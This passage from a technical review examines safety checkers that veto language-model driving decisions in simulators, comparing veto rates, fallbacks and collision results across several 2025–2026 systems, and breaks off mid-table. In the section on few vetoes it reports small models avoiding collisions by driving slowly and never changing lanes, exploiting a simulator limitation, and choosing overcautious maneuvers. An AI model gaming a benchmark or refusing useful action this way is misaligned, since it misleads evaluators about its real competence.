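The researchers added the parts of AutoAgent0 to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. Until the last step, the car simply braked whenever no trajectory passed:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Recovery triggers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | none |
| With the checker | 60.0% | 0.095 | not available |
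| With a corrected scene description | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery maneuvers (full system) | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |
| Full system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 | 26.2 |

The checker alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded, because a car that brakes and stays stopped also fails its route. Correcting the scene description reduced collisions and increased the number of successful routes. This step compares the camera's detections with the laser sensor's, and it can use the language model to judge whether a doubtful object is real.

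Recovery maneuvers raised success by another 9.4 percentage points, but collisions nearly tripled, from about 10 to 29 per 200 routes. The car was driving around obstacles instead of stopping behind them. Every recovery maneuver had passed the checker before the car began it, so a passing score does not rule out a collision.

A second set of tests compared ways of responding to a rejection:

| Response | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
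|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random maneuver from the available list | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Opus 5 chooses, standard speeds and distances | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Opus 5 chooses, program searches speeds and distances | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| As above, up to three calls without feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 |
| As above, up to three calls with feedback | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Opus 5 chose better than chance, but most of the improvement over braking came from feedback. Asking again without feedback did not increase the number of successful routes. The version with feedback both explained the rejection and removed the rejected kind of maneuver from the list, so the test can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having to choose a different kind of maneuver.

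The choice of language model mattered less. The success rate was 80.5% with Qwen3.5-9B and 83.4% with both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Qwen had 0.210 collisions per route, compared with 0.145 for Opus 5 and 0.125 for Astra. Even the smallest model had a higher success rate than braking, though its collision rate was four times as high.

### How strict the threshold should be

*AutoAgent0* also tested six thresholds on 34 routes:

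| Threshold | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Timeouts | Control steps with a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 0.176 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.40 | 85.3% | 0.118 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.43 | 88.2% | 0.059 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 0.45 | 82.4% | 0.147 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 76.5% | 0.029 | 8 | 4.2% |
| 0.84 | 64.7% | 0.000 | 12 | 8.6% |

At a setting of 0.60, the checker rejects every trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test. At 0.84, it also rejects every trajectory that ends too far from the lane center. The strictest setting prevented every collision, but the car ran out of time on 12 of the 34 routes. The loosest setting, which enforces only the hard gates, rejected trajectories more often than the moderate settings did, probably because accepting poor trajectories puts the car in more situations where no trajectory passes.

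The apparent peak at a threshold of 0.43 is weak evidence for that exact value. It gave 30 successful routes and two collisions, compared with 28 and five at 0.45. The two thresholds treat only a narrow range of trajectories differently, so much of this difference is probably chance.

At the chosen threshold, the checker rejected the selected trajectory in about one of every 90 control steps. In a separate measurement over 12 routes and 12,289 control steps, the system called Opus 5 60 times for recovery, an average of five per route, and another 24 times to check stop signs and other scene details.

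A typical recovery call took 4.2 seconds, during which the simulator paused. A real car moving at 10 meters per second would travel 42 meters in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore don't show that the system would protect a car during a real delay this long.

The researchers also tested six other safety systems around SparseDriveV2, using the same detector as AutoAgent0. One applied safe-distance rules, two used MPC, one slowed down when the network seemed uncertain, and two used a language model to choose a recovery. SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8% of 160 routes by itself, 46.3% to 61.3% with the other systems, and 83.8% with AutoAgent0. The better detector alone is therefore unlikely to explain AutoAgent0's gains.

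But the comparison put the other systems at a disadvantage. Their trajectories could replace the network's only if they scored higher, and the score rewards progress. A full stop scores at most 0.58, less than most moving trajectories score when the program predicts no collision. In one scene with animals crossing, the safe-distance rules called for braking, but the network's trajectory scored higher and the car hit the animals.

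### Ranking versions of the language model's choice

Unlike AutoAgent0, which predicts traffic with formulas, *Reason–Imagine–Act* (May 2026) uses a learned world model. It still calculates the score with a written formula. Its language model, DeepSeek V3.2, chooses one of seven maneuvers, such as speeding up or changing to the left lane. A fixed list then supplies three or four versions of that maneuver, which for a lane change are gentle, normal and fast.

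The world model predicts what would happen over the next second under each version. Its training data include deliberately disturbed drives and the moments before crashes, so that it learns what happens near the limits of safety. A program then adds up penalties. If $d$ is the shortest predicted distance to another road user in meters, and $l$ is the largest predicted distance from the lane center, the total for a maneuver other than a lane change is

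$$C=100\cdot\mathbb{1}[d<3]+\max(0,\,8-d)^2+8\max(0,\,l-1.5).$$

For lane changes, the last term is the more lenient $2\max(0,\,l-2.8)$. The car chooses the version with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the shortest distances for a gentle, normal and fast lane change are 2.5, 4 and 5 meters, and none goes more than 2.8 meters off center. The total penalties are then 130.25, 16 and 9, so the car makes the fast lane change.

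This ranking compares only versions of the maneuver that the language model chose, so it cannot replace a lane change with staying in the lane. Only separate hard rules can do that, by braking the car if a frontal collision is imminent or overriding the model's choice if every version breaks a critical limit. The model's next prompt includes the outcome, for example that a lane change would have led to a side collision, so the car braked gently instead.

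On test data, the world model's predicted positions were off by 0.85 meters on average after one second. *Reason–Imagine–Act* argues that this is accurate enough to rank a few candidates correctly. But an error of that size can move a candidate across the 3-meter threshold, where the penalty jumps by 100.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 drives in CARLA, using exact scene data from the simulator. With the world model, the car covered 80.05% of its route on average, compared with 61.21% without it. It reached its destination in 51.1% of drives instead of 30.2%, and braked hard about 25 times per route instead of 207. Drives with a collision fell from four (0.4%) to two (0.2%), a difference that could easily be chance.

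The evidence that the world model improves progress is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents collisions. Part of the improvement may also come from outside the ranking, because the world model's predictions determine how much distance CARLA's Traffic Manager keeps and how much it slows down, and the version without the world model lost this information too. *Reason–Imagine–Act* does not report how often the hard rules overrode the language model.

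### Testing a rule before storing it

A language model takes seconds to answer, so *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has it write reusable driving rules instead of choosing each maneuver. The system stores the rules in a database and uses those that fit the scene to select maneuvers. It calls GPT-4o only if no stored rule fits or the match is too weak. GPT-4o then proposes a new rule, such as changing lanes if the gap in the target lane exceeds 30 meters and the time to collision there exceeds five seconds. A program adjusts these thresholds to fit recent driving data.

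Before storing the rule, the system uses a learned model of traffic to simulate the rule's maneuver over five steps covering one second. It accepts the rule only if all of the rule's conditions hold at every predicted step.

This test makes sense for the lane-change rule because its conditions describe a safe gap that should stay safe. It makes less sense for a rule such as "if the time to collision is below two seconds, brake hard". Taken literally, the test accepts that rule only if the time to collision stays below two seconds throughout the simulation, so it would reject the rule if braking soon removed the danger.

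Based on how often the system called GPT-4o, Cui and colleagues calculated that the model made roughly 39,000 proposals in 1,000 simulated highway drives. Of these, 2.1% (about 800) did not have the required format and 18.0% (about 7,000) failed the simulation. The system accepted the other 31,000 or so, but all but 57 repeated rules it already had. The 57 new rules increased the database from 88 to 145. A manual review found 54 of them consistent with driving guidelines. The other three were too specific and never applied again.

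As the database grew, the share of decisions that required GPT-4o fell from 70% in the first 250 drives to 12.8% in the last 250. The final collision rate was 5.67%, compared with 9.63% for a version that could not add rules. Each drive lasted only 20 seconds and took place in deliberately difficult traffic. Cui and colleagues do not consider these rates good enough for real roads.

New rules helped in the experiments, but it is unclear how much the acceptance test contributed because no version stored GPT-4o's rules without testing them. The system simulates each maneuver again before the car performs it. When Cui and colleagues replaced the learned traffic model with the assumption that every vehicle keeps its velocity, the collision rate rose from 5.67% to 8.47%.

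The second simulation ranks trajectories but cannot reject them. It subtracts one point for each predicted step with a time to collision below two seconds and adds half a point for each unit of progress. If the unit is a meter, two extra meters of progress offset one dangerous step.

### A language model as the collision checker

*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to check maneuvers that a larger one, Qwen-Plus, suggests in highway-env while a reinforcement learner trains. Before the car follows a suggestion, the small model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, estimates the probability that following it would lead to a collision. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, written safety rules override the suggestion and make the car brake, stay in its lane or keep its distance.

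The predictor learned which maneuvers are dangerous from 40,000 examples, without a formula that defines danger. Half of the examples were maneuvers from the last three frames before a crash, and half came from moments without a collision risk. These labels can be misleading. If a car brakes correctly but too late, the braking is labeled dangerous. If a lane change makes a crash unavoidable four frames later, it falls outside the dangerous examples and could even appear among the safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, by contrast, blocks such early mistakes by design.

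The even split also differs from real driving, where most maneuvers are safe. Suppose a predictor is right 95% of the time for both safe and dangerous maneuvers, and one maneuver in 100 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 maneuvers, it would reject 95 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones, so more than four out of five rejections would be false alarms.

Wu and colleagues do not report the predictor's accuracy, false alarms or number of vetoes. They compare the predictor with a conventional one, based on decision trees, in the same system. In the second half of training, drives lasted 24.9 seconds on average with the language model and 24.4 with the conventional predictor. The difference is small, and each version was trained only once.

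Drives ended only after a collision or 40 seconds, so an average of 24.9 seconds means that at least 38% of them ended in a collision. The predictor may not have missed all of these collisions, because it checks the language model's suggestions, while the reinforcement learner made most of the decisions late in training.

As with SafeAuto's traffic rules, engineers can find a gap in AutoAgent0's formula by reading it, and they can close it by changing a weight. SARAD's predictor is learned, so engineers can find its weaknesses only by testing it, and retraining it to fix one may introduce another.

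Computing NAVSIM's score requires the recorded movements of the other vehicles, which a car on the road can't know in advance. AutoAgent0 replaces them with a forecast, whereas *LWDrive* trains a small network to estimate the score directly. A learned checker like this can pick up patterns that a simple forecast misses.

But the score a learned scorer has to imitate can change abruptly. In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a scene in which moving a trajectory's requested endpoint 5 centimeters sideways changed that score from 100 to 0. When they gave the learned scorers of six driving systems more trajectories to choose from, the best available trajectory improved, but the ones the scorers picked got worse. A larger selection also contains more bad trajectories that a scorer might overrate.

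The proposed remedy replaces a trajectory only if two separately trained scorers both predict an improvement. Combined with a more careful search, this method reduced the number of trajectories with a written score of zero from about 198 to 137 on 12,146 recorded scenes. It repaired about 100 of the original failures but introduced about 40 new ones.

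## How often proposals are rejected and what the rejections cost

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the planner vetoed GPT-4's proposals while their checked highway system made 300-odd lane choices without a collision. The absence of collisions could mean that GPT-4 picked a workable lane almost every time or that the planner stopped many bad choices.

In Wang and colleagues' second case study, on lane changes, the complete system had no collisions, while a version without the fallback collided in 23.1% of drives. (That percentage fits three drives out of 13, although they report 17.) Some drives therefore depended on the fallback, but it may also have braked in others where there would have been no collision.

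### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The first-proposal veto rate is the share of decisions in which the checker rejects the model's first choice. It comes closest to measuring how well the model chooses. The total veto rate is the share of decisions in which the checker rejects every proposal, leaving the car with only its fallback. The fail-safe rate is the share of time steps in which the car executes the fallback, so it reflects how much the rejections affect the drive.

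Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and the checker rejects its first proposal in 90 of them, so the first-proposal veto rate is 9%. The second or third proposal passes in 80 of those cases, so the total veto rate is 1%. If the car brakes for a single step in each of the remaining ten cases, the fail-safe rate is also 1%. If it stops and stands still for 20 steps each time, the fallback takes up about a sixth of the drive.

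Lin and colleagues report all three rates for SanDRA, but from different tests. On recorded scenes, they measure safe@k, the share of scenes in which at least one of the model's first k proposals passes the checker. The first-proposal veto rate is therefore 100% minus safe@1, and with three proposals the total veto rate is 100% minus safe@3. They measure the fail-safe rate in simulated drives, but don't report how often the first proposal failed in those drives.

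Two other published counts each measure something different, so the three systems cannot be ranked by these numbers. *AutoAgent0* reports 68 searches for a recovery maneuver in 12,049 control steps, but a recovery starts when a driving network's trajectories are rejected, before any language model has chosen a maneuver. Atsuta and colleagues report two rejected lane changes out of 133, counting only those that stayed infeasible after the planner had tried to make them work.

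### First proposals in 800 urban scenes

For their open-loop test, Lin and colleagues took 800 scenes from MONA, a dataset of recorded city traffic. In each scene, a program picked a vehicle at random, removed it and gave SanDRA its starting position and speed. The model returned three ranked pairs of actions. The checker tested them against the other vehicles' recorded paths but did not apply traffic rules.

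The results by type of action pool several versions of the test:

| Action | Safe@1 | Safe@3 | Vetoed first proposals with a later one that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 90.8% | 98.8% | 87% |
| Accelerate | 85.5% | 97.9% | 86% |
| Decelerate | 92.0% | 99.0% | 88% |
| Follow lane | 90.5% | 98.8% | 87% |
| Change left | 83.9% | 98.2% | 89% |
| Change right | 74.3% | 97.1% | 89% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For keeping speed, the checker vetoed the first proposal in 9.2% of cases and all three in 1.2%. The second or third proposal therefore passed in 8.0% of cases, which is 87% of those in which the first was vetoed. This share is nearly the same in every row, even though the first-proposal veto rate ranges from 8% to about 26%.

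The rows appear to sort the scenes by what the recorded driver did rather than by what the model proposed, so they probably do not show that the checker rejected a quarter of the model's proposals to change right. The percentages for changing right are consistent with 35 cases, and those for changing left with 56. Drivers in one of the two datasets moved right in 0.6% of scenes and left in 1.0%, which would be five and eight scenes out of 800. Seven versions of the test on those scenes would give exactly 35 and 56 cases. Lin and colleagues seem to read the rows as the model's proposals, since they explain the high score for decelerating by the distance it preserves.

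If so, 74.3% means that the model's first proposal usually passed in about five scenes where a person moved right. That proposal matched the driver's recorded combination of speed and lane action in 0% of these cases. How often the checker vetoes a proposed lane change is not reported.

A pass rate of about 90% is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the possible answers would have passed. When the recorded driver stayed in lane, the model's first choice matched the driver's action only 40.4% of the time, yet 90.5% of first choices passed. Many scenes evidently had several acceptable answers, so a random choice might have passed fairly often. Lin and colleagues ran all 12 combinations of actions through the checker in random order, but reported only how long this took.

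A checker can reject a lane change that poses no danger if the car cannot complete it within the checker's time horizon. Lin and colleagues tested horizons of 0.4, 1 and 2 seconds and expected the longest to be the strictest. Scores did not fall as the horizon grew, which they attribute to lane changes that the car could not complete within the shorter horizons. At the permitted sideways acceleration of 4 meters per second squared, a car moves 0.32 meters sideways in 0.4 seconds. The car in the earlier example must move 0.85 meters to touch the next lane, so a 0.4-second check would reject its lane change even on an empty road.

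### How prompts and training change the veto rate

Lin and colleagues compared three driving styles with GPT-4o: no command, "driving aggressively" and "driving cautiously". On average, at least one of the model's three proposals passed in 99.8% of scenes, so all three failed in only one or two scenes out of 800. The cautious command gave the best results for both the first proposal and the full list. They also report 100% with the fallback included, but this adds no information about the model, since the fallback is meant for scenes in which the model's proposals fail.

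Adding three traffic rules to the prompt made little difference, but fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made much more. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller open model Qwen3-8B on recorded highway driving. Both then scored above 99% on safe@1 in the urban scenes, so the checker vetoed fewer than eight first proposals in 800.

This large improvement may come more from imitating the recorded drivers than from recognizing danger. A recorded driver's action should nearly always pass the check, because a real car carried it out among the same vehicles without crashing. More than 98% of the recorded drivers in both datasets stayed in their lane, and most kept a steady speed. A model that learns to propose the same actions will seldom fail a one-second check.

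Another weakness was that the training examples put the driver's action first and filled the other two places with available actions in random order. A model trained on them learns little about which action to propose second, which is the choice that matters when the checker rejects the first.

The choice of model and the language of the prompt can change how boldly the system drives. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 written traffic scenes, each with three options ranging from assertive to cautious. No checker reviewed the choices. In 1,500 versions of a freeway merge, the models chose to merge forcefully 403 times, even if that made traffic on the main road brake hard.

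GPT-4o chose the cautious option more often than the other two models. French prompts led to bolder merges than English ones, and merges were also bolder when the passenger was in a hurry. Most checkers would probably reject many of the 403 forceful merges, so a rejection rate measured with GPT-4o and a calm passenger may not hold for another model or a passenger in a hurry.

### SanDRA against DiLu in simulated traffic

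Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, the unchecked system with a memory of past drives, in a closed-loop test in highway-env. They used three settings: four lanes with lighter traffic, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with denser traffic. Each setting had ten random starting situations, and each version of the system drove each situation three times, for 30 drives per setting. Each drive lasted six seconds and consisted of 30 decisions.

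SanDRA used GPT-4o, with the traffic rules and the command "do not change lanes too often" in its prompt. DiLu could not add new cases to its memory during the test. The simulator has no emergency braking, so Lin and colleagues strengthened its "slower" command to serve as the fallback.

The table gives the results for the three settings in the order above:

| Version | Drives without a collision | Fail-safe rate | Average distance in completed drives (m) |
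|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, no checker | 93.3% / 53.3% / 76.7% | none | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 |
| SanDRA, most likely predictions | 83.3% / 73.3% / 83.3% | 6.5% / 6.8% / 7.3% | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 |
| Same, with traffic rules | 100% / 96.7% / 100% | 25.2% / 25.0% / 26.1% | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 |
| SanDRA, set-based predictions | 100% / 100% / 100% | 3.8% / 7.4% / 7.9% | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 |
| Same, with traffic rules | 100% / 100% / 100% | 25.9% / 26.9% / 25.8% | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 |

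DiLu's worst result was in the denser four-lane traffic, where it crashed in 14 of 30 drives. In one of those crashes, it started close behind another car, didn't allow for how the gap would change as it braked, and hit that car at the eighth decision, 1.6 seconds into the drive. From the same start, SanDRA with set-based predictions rejected everything the model proposed for the first few steps and braked until it had enough room.

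Both versions with set-based predictions completed all 90 of their drives. The drives total only nine minutes per version, from 30 different starts, but they include the setting in which DiLu crashed almost half the time.

A checker that relied on predictions of what other cars would most likely do was not clearly better than no checker. In the lightest traffic, SanDRA without traffic rules completed 25 of 30 drives, while DiLu, which has no checker, completed 28. That difference could easily be due to chance, and SanDRA's collisions came later on average. SanDRA did better in the two denser settings. The checker could still approve a maneuver that became unsafe as soon as another car braked, and by the time the predictions reflected the braking, even the fallback could be too late.

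The test doesn't isolate the effect of the checker, because the two systems also have different prompts and DiLu draws on stored examples. A version of SanDRA that executed GPT-4o's first proposal unchecked would have isolated that effect, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

### What the fallback cost

Without traffic rules, the emergency braking fallback ran in 3.8% to 7.9% of time steps. Set-based predictions make the check stricter about what other cars might do, but in the lightest traffic they led to less emergency braking than most-likely predictions (3.8% of time steps against 6.5%). This may be because the set-based check covered only the next 1.6 seconds instead of three, or because a car that keeps larger gaps gets into fewer situations where every proposal fails.

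With traffic rules in the checker, the fail-safe rate rose to between 25.0% and 26.9%, or about eight of the 30 steps. The car also covered less ground. With set-based predictions in the lightest traffic, the average distance fell from 113.6 to 85.6 meters, which means the average speed fell from 18.9 to 14.3 meters per second. These distances are comparable because both versions finished every drive. DiLu's 94.8 meters in the denser four-lane traffic is an average over only the 16 drives it completed.

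Part of the high fail-safe rate comes from the simulator, which starts most drives with too short a gap to the car ahead, so the first steps go to emergency braking. For example, when both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, SanDRA's rule requires a gap of 24.7 meters. If they start 15 meters apart and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 meters per second squared while the other car holds its speed, the gap is still slightly too short after two steps. After three steps it is 16.1 meters, and the slower ego vehicle needs only 12.3. Those three steps are 10% of a six-second drive but would be 1% of a one-minute drive.

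The starting gap may not explain all the rejections, though. With set-based predictions and traffic rules, the car broke the distance rule in only 1.6 to 2.4 steps per drive on average, while the fallback ran for about eight steps. Many proposals probably still failed after the car had regained the required gap, because it could lose the gap again within the next 1.6 seconds.

Lin and colleagues do not separate the opening steps from the rest. If all eight fallback steps occurred at the start, the fail-safe rate in a one-minute drive would be below 3%. If they were spread evenly, it would stay at about 26%. The published figures are consistent with both rates, but a passenger would find the car slightly hesitant at the lower rate and intolerably so at the higher one.

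The fail-safe rate also leaves out some of the checker's effect on driving. With set-based predictions and no traffic rules, the fail-safe ran in less than 8% of steps, but the car broke the rule against unjustified abrupt braking in about half of all steps. Since braking in the fail-safe counts as justified, the violations should have come from maneuvers that the checker had approved. Lin and colleagues attribute them to the larger gaps that set-based predictions maintain. Such braking is easy to overlook when proposals come as a ranked list, because the checker can reject two brisk maneuvers and accept a third that brakes hard without triggering the fail-safe.

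Traffic rules in the checker considerably reduced the abrupt braking. But the best version satisfied all three rules at once in only about 21 of 30 steps, compared with 8 to 12 for DiLu.

### Vetoes of safe maneuvers

Some of the rejected maneuvers would have been safe. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing the results of look-ahead checks with what happened next in the simulator, for 27,030 candidate actions from 250 simulated drives. A check that assumed surrounding vehicles would keep a constant velocity detected 89.1% of dangerous actions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.1%. A check that used a learned prediction model detected 94.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

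These small percentages can add up to many needless vetoes. If one action in 20 is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that a check rejects, the constant-velocity check would reject about 446 dangerous actions and 580 safe ones out of 10,000. The learned model would reject about 473 dangerous actions and 276 safe ones. It would therefore have a lower veto rate, 7.5% instead of 10.3%, while stopping more of the dangerous actions.

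On recorded highway traffic, the learned model's false-alarm rate rose to 10.0%. Lin and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for SanDRA. Set-based predictions allow for other cars braking as hard as they can, which most cars aren't doing at any given moment, so many vetoes based on these predictions would count as false alarms by this measure even when the checker is working as intended.

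### Few vetoes and poor driving

A low veto rate can also come from a model that hardly drives. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, as drivers in the highway-env simulator without a checker. At each step, the model received its own speed and the time to collision in the left, center and right lanes, then chose one of the simulator's five maneuvers. Its instructions were to put safety first but to aim for about 30 meters per second where this was safe.

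Each model made 100 drives in each of three settings. The table compares them with a conventional reinforcement learner and gives the share of drives without a collision, followed by the average speed. Anvar and colleagues report speed as a score from 0 to 1, converted here to meters per second:

| Driver | Standard highway | Lighter version of the highway simulation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
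| Qwen3-14B | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s |
| Gemma3-12B | 91%, 20.7 m/s | 94%, 20.5 m/s | 75%, 21.4 m/s |
| Reinforcement learner | 89%, 26.8 m/s | 79%, 26.4 m/s | 73%, 27.4 m/s |

On the two highways, the language models avoided collisions in 72% to 94% of drives, about as often as the reinforcement learner. They did this by driving at close to 20 meters per second, the bottom of the speed scale, and almost never changing lanes. Gemma3-12B averaged zero lane changes in all three settings, while the reinforcement learner made four or five per drive on the standard highway.

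Driving slowly works in this simulator because the other cars pull ahead and leave the ego vehicle on an emptier road. Anvar and colleagues describe this as exploiting a limitation of the simulator. Driving slowly helped much less in the merging scene, where Qwen3-14B completed fewer than a third of its drives. The models' four numbers also left out information that matters for merging, such as other cars' turn signals and exact positions in their lanes.

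The models chose cautious maneuvers even when caution was the worse choice. In one example, the time to collision was one second in the left and center lanes and four seconds in the right lane. Anvar and colleagues judged that a person would move right, but both models chose to slow down. In another, the car was traveling at 25 meters per second with six seconds to a collision in its own lane. Both models chose to hold that speed, where a person would have sped up.

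On an open highway, a checker would probably veto few proposals to slow down or stay in lane, since these maneuvers pass most safety tests. A model that mostly proposed them would then have a low veto rate, which could be mistaken for evidence that it drives well. To rule this out, studies need to report speed, distance and lane changes alongside the veto rate. Lin and colleagues report distance.

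A checker can also reject nothing because its rules are never triggered. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a supervisor hands control to a backup controller if the driving model breaks either of two rules. Neither rule was triggered in the tests, and the supervisor's entire measured effect came from limits it places on steering and throttle during normal driving.

In *Patronus* (Pal, 2026), a conventional planner builds a menu of up to six trajectories and blocks the unsafe ones, and a vision-language model chooses from the rest. A separate veto tests emergency requests that fall outside the menu, such as a sudden swerve. Pal examined 36 drives in CARLA, about 33 minutes in total, and found that this veto had never triggered. The program that reads the model's answers was turning requests to brake or swerve into ordinary menu choices before they reached the veto.

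The safety checker vetoed no emergency requests from the model in 39,207 control steps. But the car stood still for 48.9% of that time and spent 22.9% of it waiting for the model to plan how to get unstuck. Four of the 36 drives included a collision. An error in the planner's road-width test also blocked almost every lane change before the model could choose it, and the veto count did not include these rejections.

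## What happens after a rejection and whether asking the model again helps

When the checker rejects a maneuver, the car is still moving and needs another action within moments. SanDRA takes the next proposal on the model's ranked list. Wang and colleagues' system tells the model that its lane is infeasible and asks for another. A program can also choose a permitted action without asking the model again. All three methods can fail, so the car also needs a fallback.

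### Using alternatives that already exist

Trying the next maneuver on a ranked list after a rejection takes almost no extra time, because the model has already written the alternatives. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 5.56 seconds for an answer from GPT-4o and 0.033 seconds for the safety check. At 30 meters per second, a car covers 167 meters while GPT-4o answers and one meter while the checker runs.

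In the recorded city scenes, the second or third proposal passed in nearly nine out of ten cases where the checker had rejected the first. But the model ranks its proposals without feedback from the checker, so the alternatives can share the first one's flaw. At the German intersection, GPT-4o's first two proposals moved the car to the right lane, and the checker rejected both because of a predicted collision.

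The checker could even work without a list. SanDRA has only 12 combinations of speed and lane actions, and Lin and colleagues found that checking all of them took less time than waiting for the model's answer. A program could work out every permitted action while the model is still generating its answer, then use the model's choice among them. They did not test this design. The model would still be useful for choosing a safe action that suits the route or the passenger, which the checker cannot do.

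*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for simulated highways. If the risk on one side of the car is too high, fixed rules remove the lane change in that direction, and GPT-4o-mini chooses from the remaining maneuvers. With the rules switched off, the model attempted unsafe lane changes in 20% to 30% of high-risk cases and took about twice as long to respond.

### How hard the fallback brakes

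If no lane is feasible, the car in Wang and colleagues' first case study stays in its lane and brakes. Its acceleration is

$$a=-\frac{v_e^2-v_s^2}{2\,(\underline{x}_l-x_e-\epsilon)},$$

where $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $v_s$ is the speed of the car ahead. The ego vehicle is at $x_e$, the car ahead is at $\underline{x}_l$ or further on, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. This is the standard formula for slowing from one speed to another within a given distance.

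Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 meters per second and the car ahead at 20. The gap could be as small as 20 meters, and the margin is 5 meters. The formula gives an acceleration of −500/30, or −16.7 meters per second squared. This is braking at 1.7 times the acceleration of gravity, about twice what an ordinary car can manage on dry asphalt.

The number is so high because the formula treats the other car's position as fixed. If that car continues at 20 meters per second, the ego vehicle only has to slow by 10 meters per second before it closes 15 meters of the gap, which takes braking of 3.3 meters per second squared. If the other car brakes to a stop at 8 meters per second squared, the ego vehicle has to brake at about 11.3 meters per second squared. Most cars can't brake that hard, so the fallback comes too late.

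When both vehicles are at the same speed, the formula gives no braking, however short the gap, so the ego vehicle starts to brake only after the car ahead has slowed down. If the ego vehicle is slower, the formula gives acceleration, although the program may well prevent this.

Wang and colleagues also ignore the car behind. They call this optimistic and justify it by noting that their ego vehicle drives faster than the rest of the simulated traffic. On a real road, a driver might follow 20 meters behind the ego vehicle, with both cars traveling at 30 meters per second, take a second to react and then brake equally hard. If the ego vehicle slows to 20 meters per second, the gap shrinks by 10 meters. If it stops, the driver behind needs 30 meters, so the cars collide.

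### A fallback that is ready in advance

SanDRA is designed to compute a fail-safe plan alongside every decision. The plan must end in what Lin and colleagues call an invariably safe state, where the car can remain indefinitely without danger. Stopping can achieve this on a city street but would be dangerous in a highway lane, so their highway example hands control to a cruise controller mathematically proven to keep a safe distance.

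To show that such a plan always exists, they rely on a proof by induction that Pek and Althoff published in 2021. The car starts with a valid fail-safe plan and begins a new maneuver only after the program has found another fail-safe plan to follow it. If the program finds none, the car carries out the plan it already has, which ends in a safe state. Either way, the car has a valid plan at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it holds even if the model's answer is late or nonsensical.

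The proof holds only if other road users stay within the predicted limits and the car has a valid plan at the start. In most of SanDRA's simulated highway drives, the car began too close to the one ahead, so some of these drives may have started without a valid plan.

The highway tests also did not use a fail-safe plan of this kind. Lin and colleagues' strengthened "slower" command lowers the target speed by 15 meters per second, with a time constant of 0.6 seconds. An ordinary speed controller initially brakes at the speed difference divided by the time constant, which here is 25 meters per second squared. The checker assumed the car could brake at no more than 6 meters per second squared. Unless the simulator limits braking elsewhere, the collision-free drives may depend partly on a fallback that no real car could perform.

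### A lane change in stages

In their second case study, Wang and colleagues had the language model change lanes step by step. A state machine, a fixed diagram of the permitted steps, includes the states "Stay", "Attempt" and "Finish". Before each transition, the model checks that the diagram allows it and that the time to collision is above a threshold. It also classifies nearby drivers as cooperative or aggressive, based on their times to collision over the last three steps.

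A reflection module checks whether the model follows the diagram and the safety requirement. If the model violates either, the module corrects the error and explains it. The module leaves the judgment about other drivers to the model. An MPC planner then tests the maneuver and carries it out.

In one example, the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and needs to move left, but there is not enough room. The model chooses "Stay", and the vehicle accelerates past a car in the left lane. Once there is a gap, the model chooses "Attempt", and the vehicle moves to the line between the two lanes. Based on how the car behind responds, the model classifies its driver as cooperative and chooses "Finish".

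Moving partway shows the model how the other driver reacts, which a single check of the lane change can't. But highway-env's cars make room according to a formula, so success in this simulation is weak evidence that the maneuver would work with drivers who refuse to yield.

| Version | Collisions | Successful lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Drive Like a Human* | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Complete system | 0% | 100% |
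| Without the fallback | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Without the reflection module | 0% | 92.3% |

The results for *Drive Like a Human*, eight collisions and seven successes, are consistent with the reported 17 episodes. The versions with a part removed probably ran for only 13 episodes each, since their rates of 23.1% and 92.3% equal three and 12 out of 13, and the reflection module's whole benefit was one lane change.

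One failure is too few to show that reflection helps. If one drive was going to fail with or without reflection, chance would put it in the group without reflection nearly half the time. The three collisions without the fallback are better evidence that the fallback matters, although chance alone would put all three in that group about one time in ten.

The one failed drive without the reflection module did not end in a collision, because the planner and the fallback were still working. If the module helped at all, it helped the car finish the lane change. Any benefit may not have come from the explanations alone, because removing the module also removed an extra check.

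### Asking again or choosing for the model

GuardAD, the rule checker by Zhang, Yue and colleagues, normally responds to a violation by adding the active constraints to the prompt and asking the driving model again. The researchers compared this with two alternatives that don't query the model again. In one, a program removes the forbidden actions and chooses the remaining action that the model scored highest. In the other, the car performs a cautious action such as stopping.

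They ran the comparison with the DriveLM model on the recorded accidents and near-accidents of VRU-Accident. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 graded the results, and each cell gives GPT-4o's figure first:

| Response to a violation | Accident rate | Score on the benchmark's questions |
|---|---|---|
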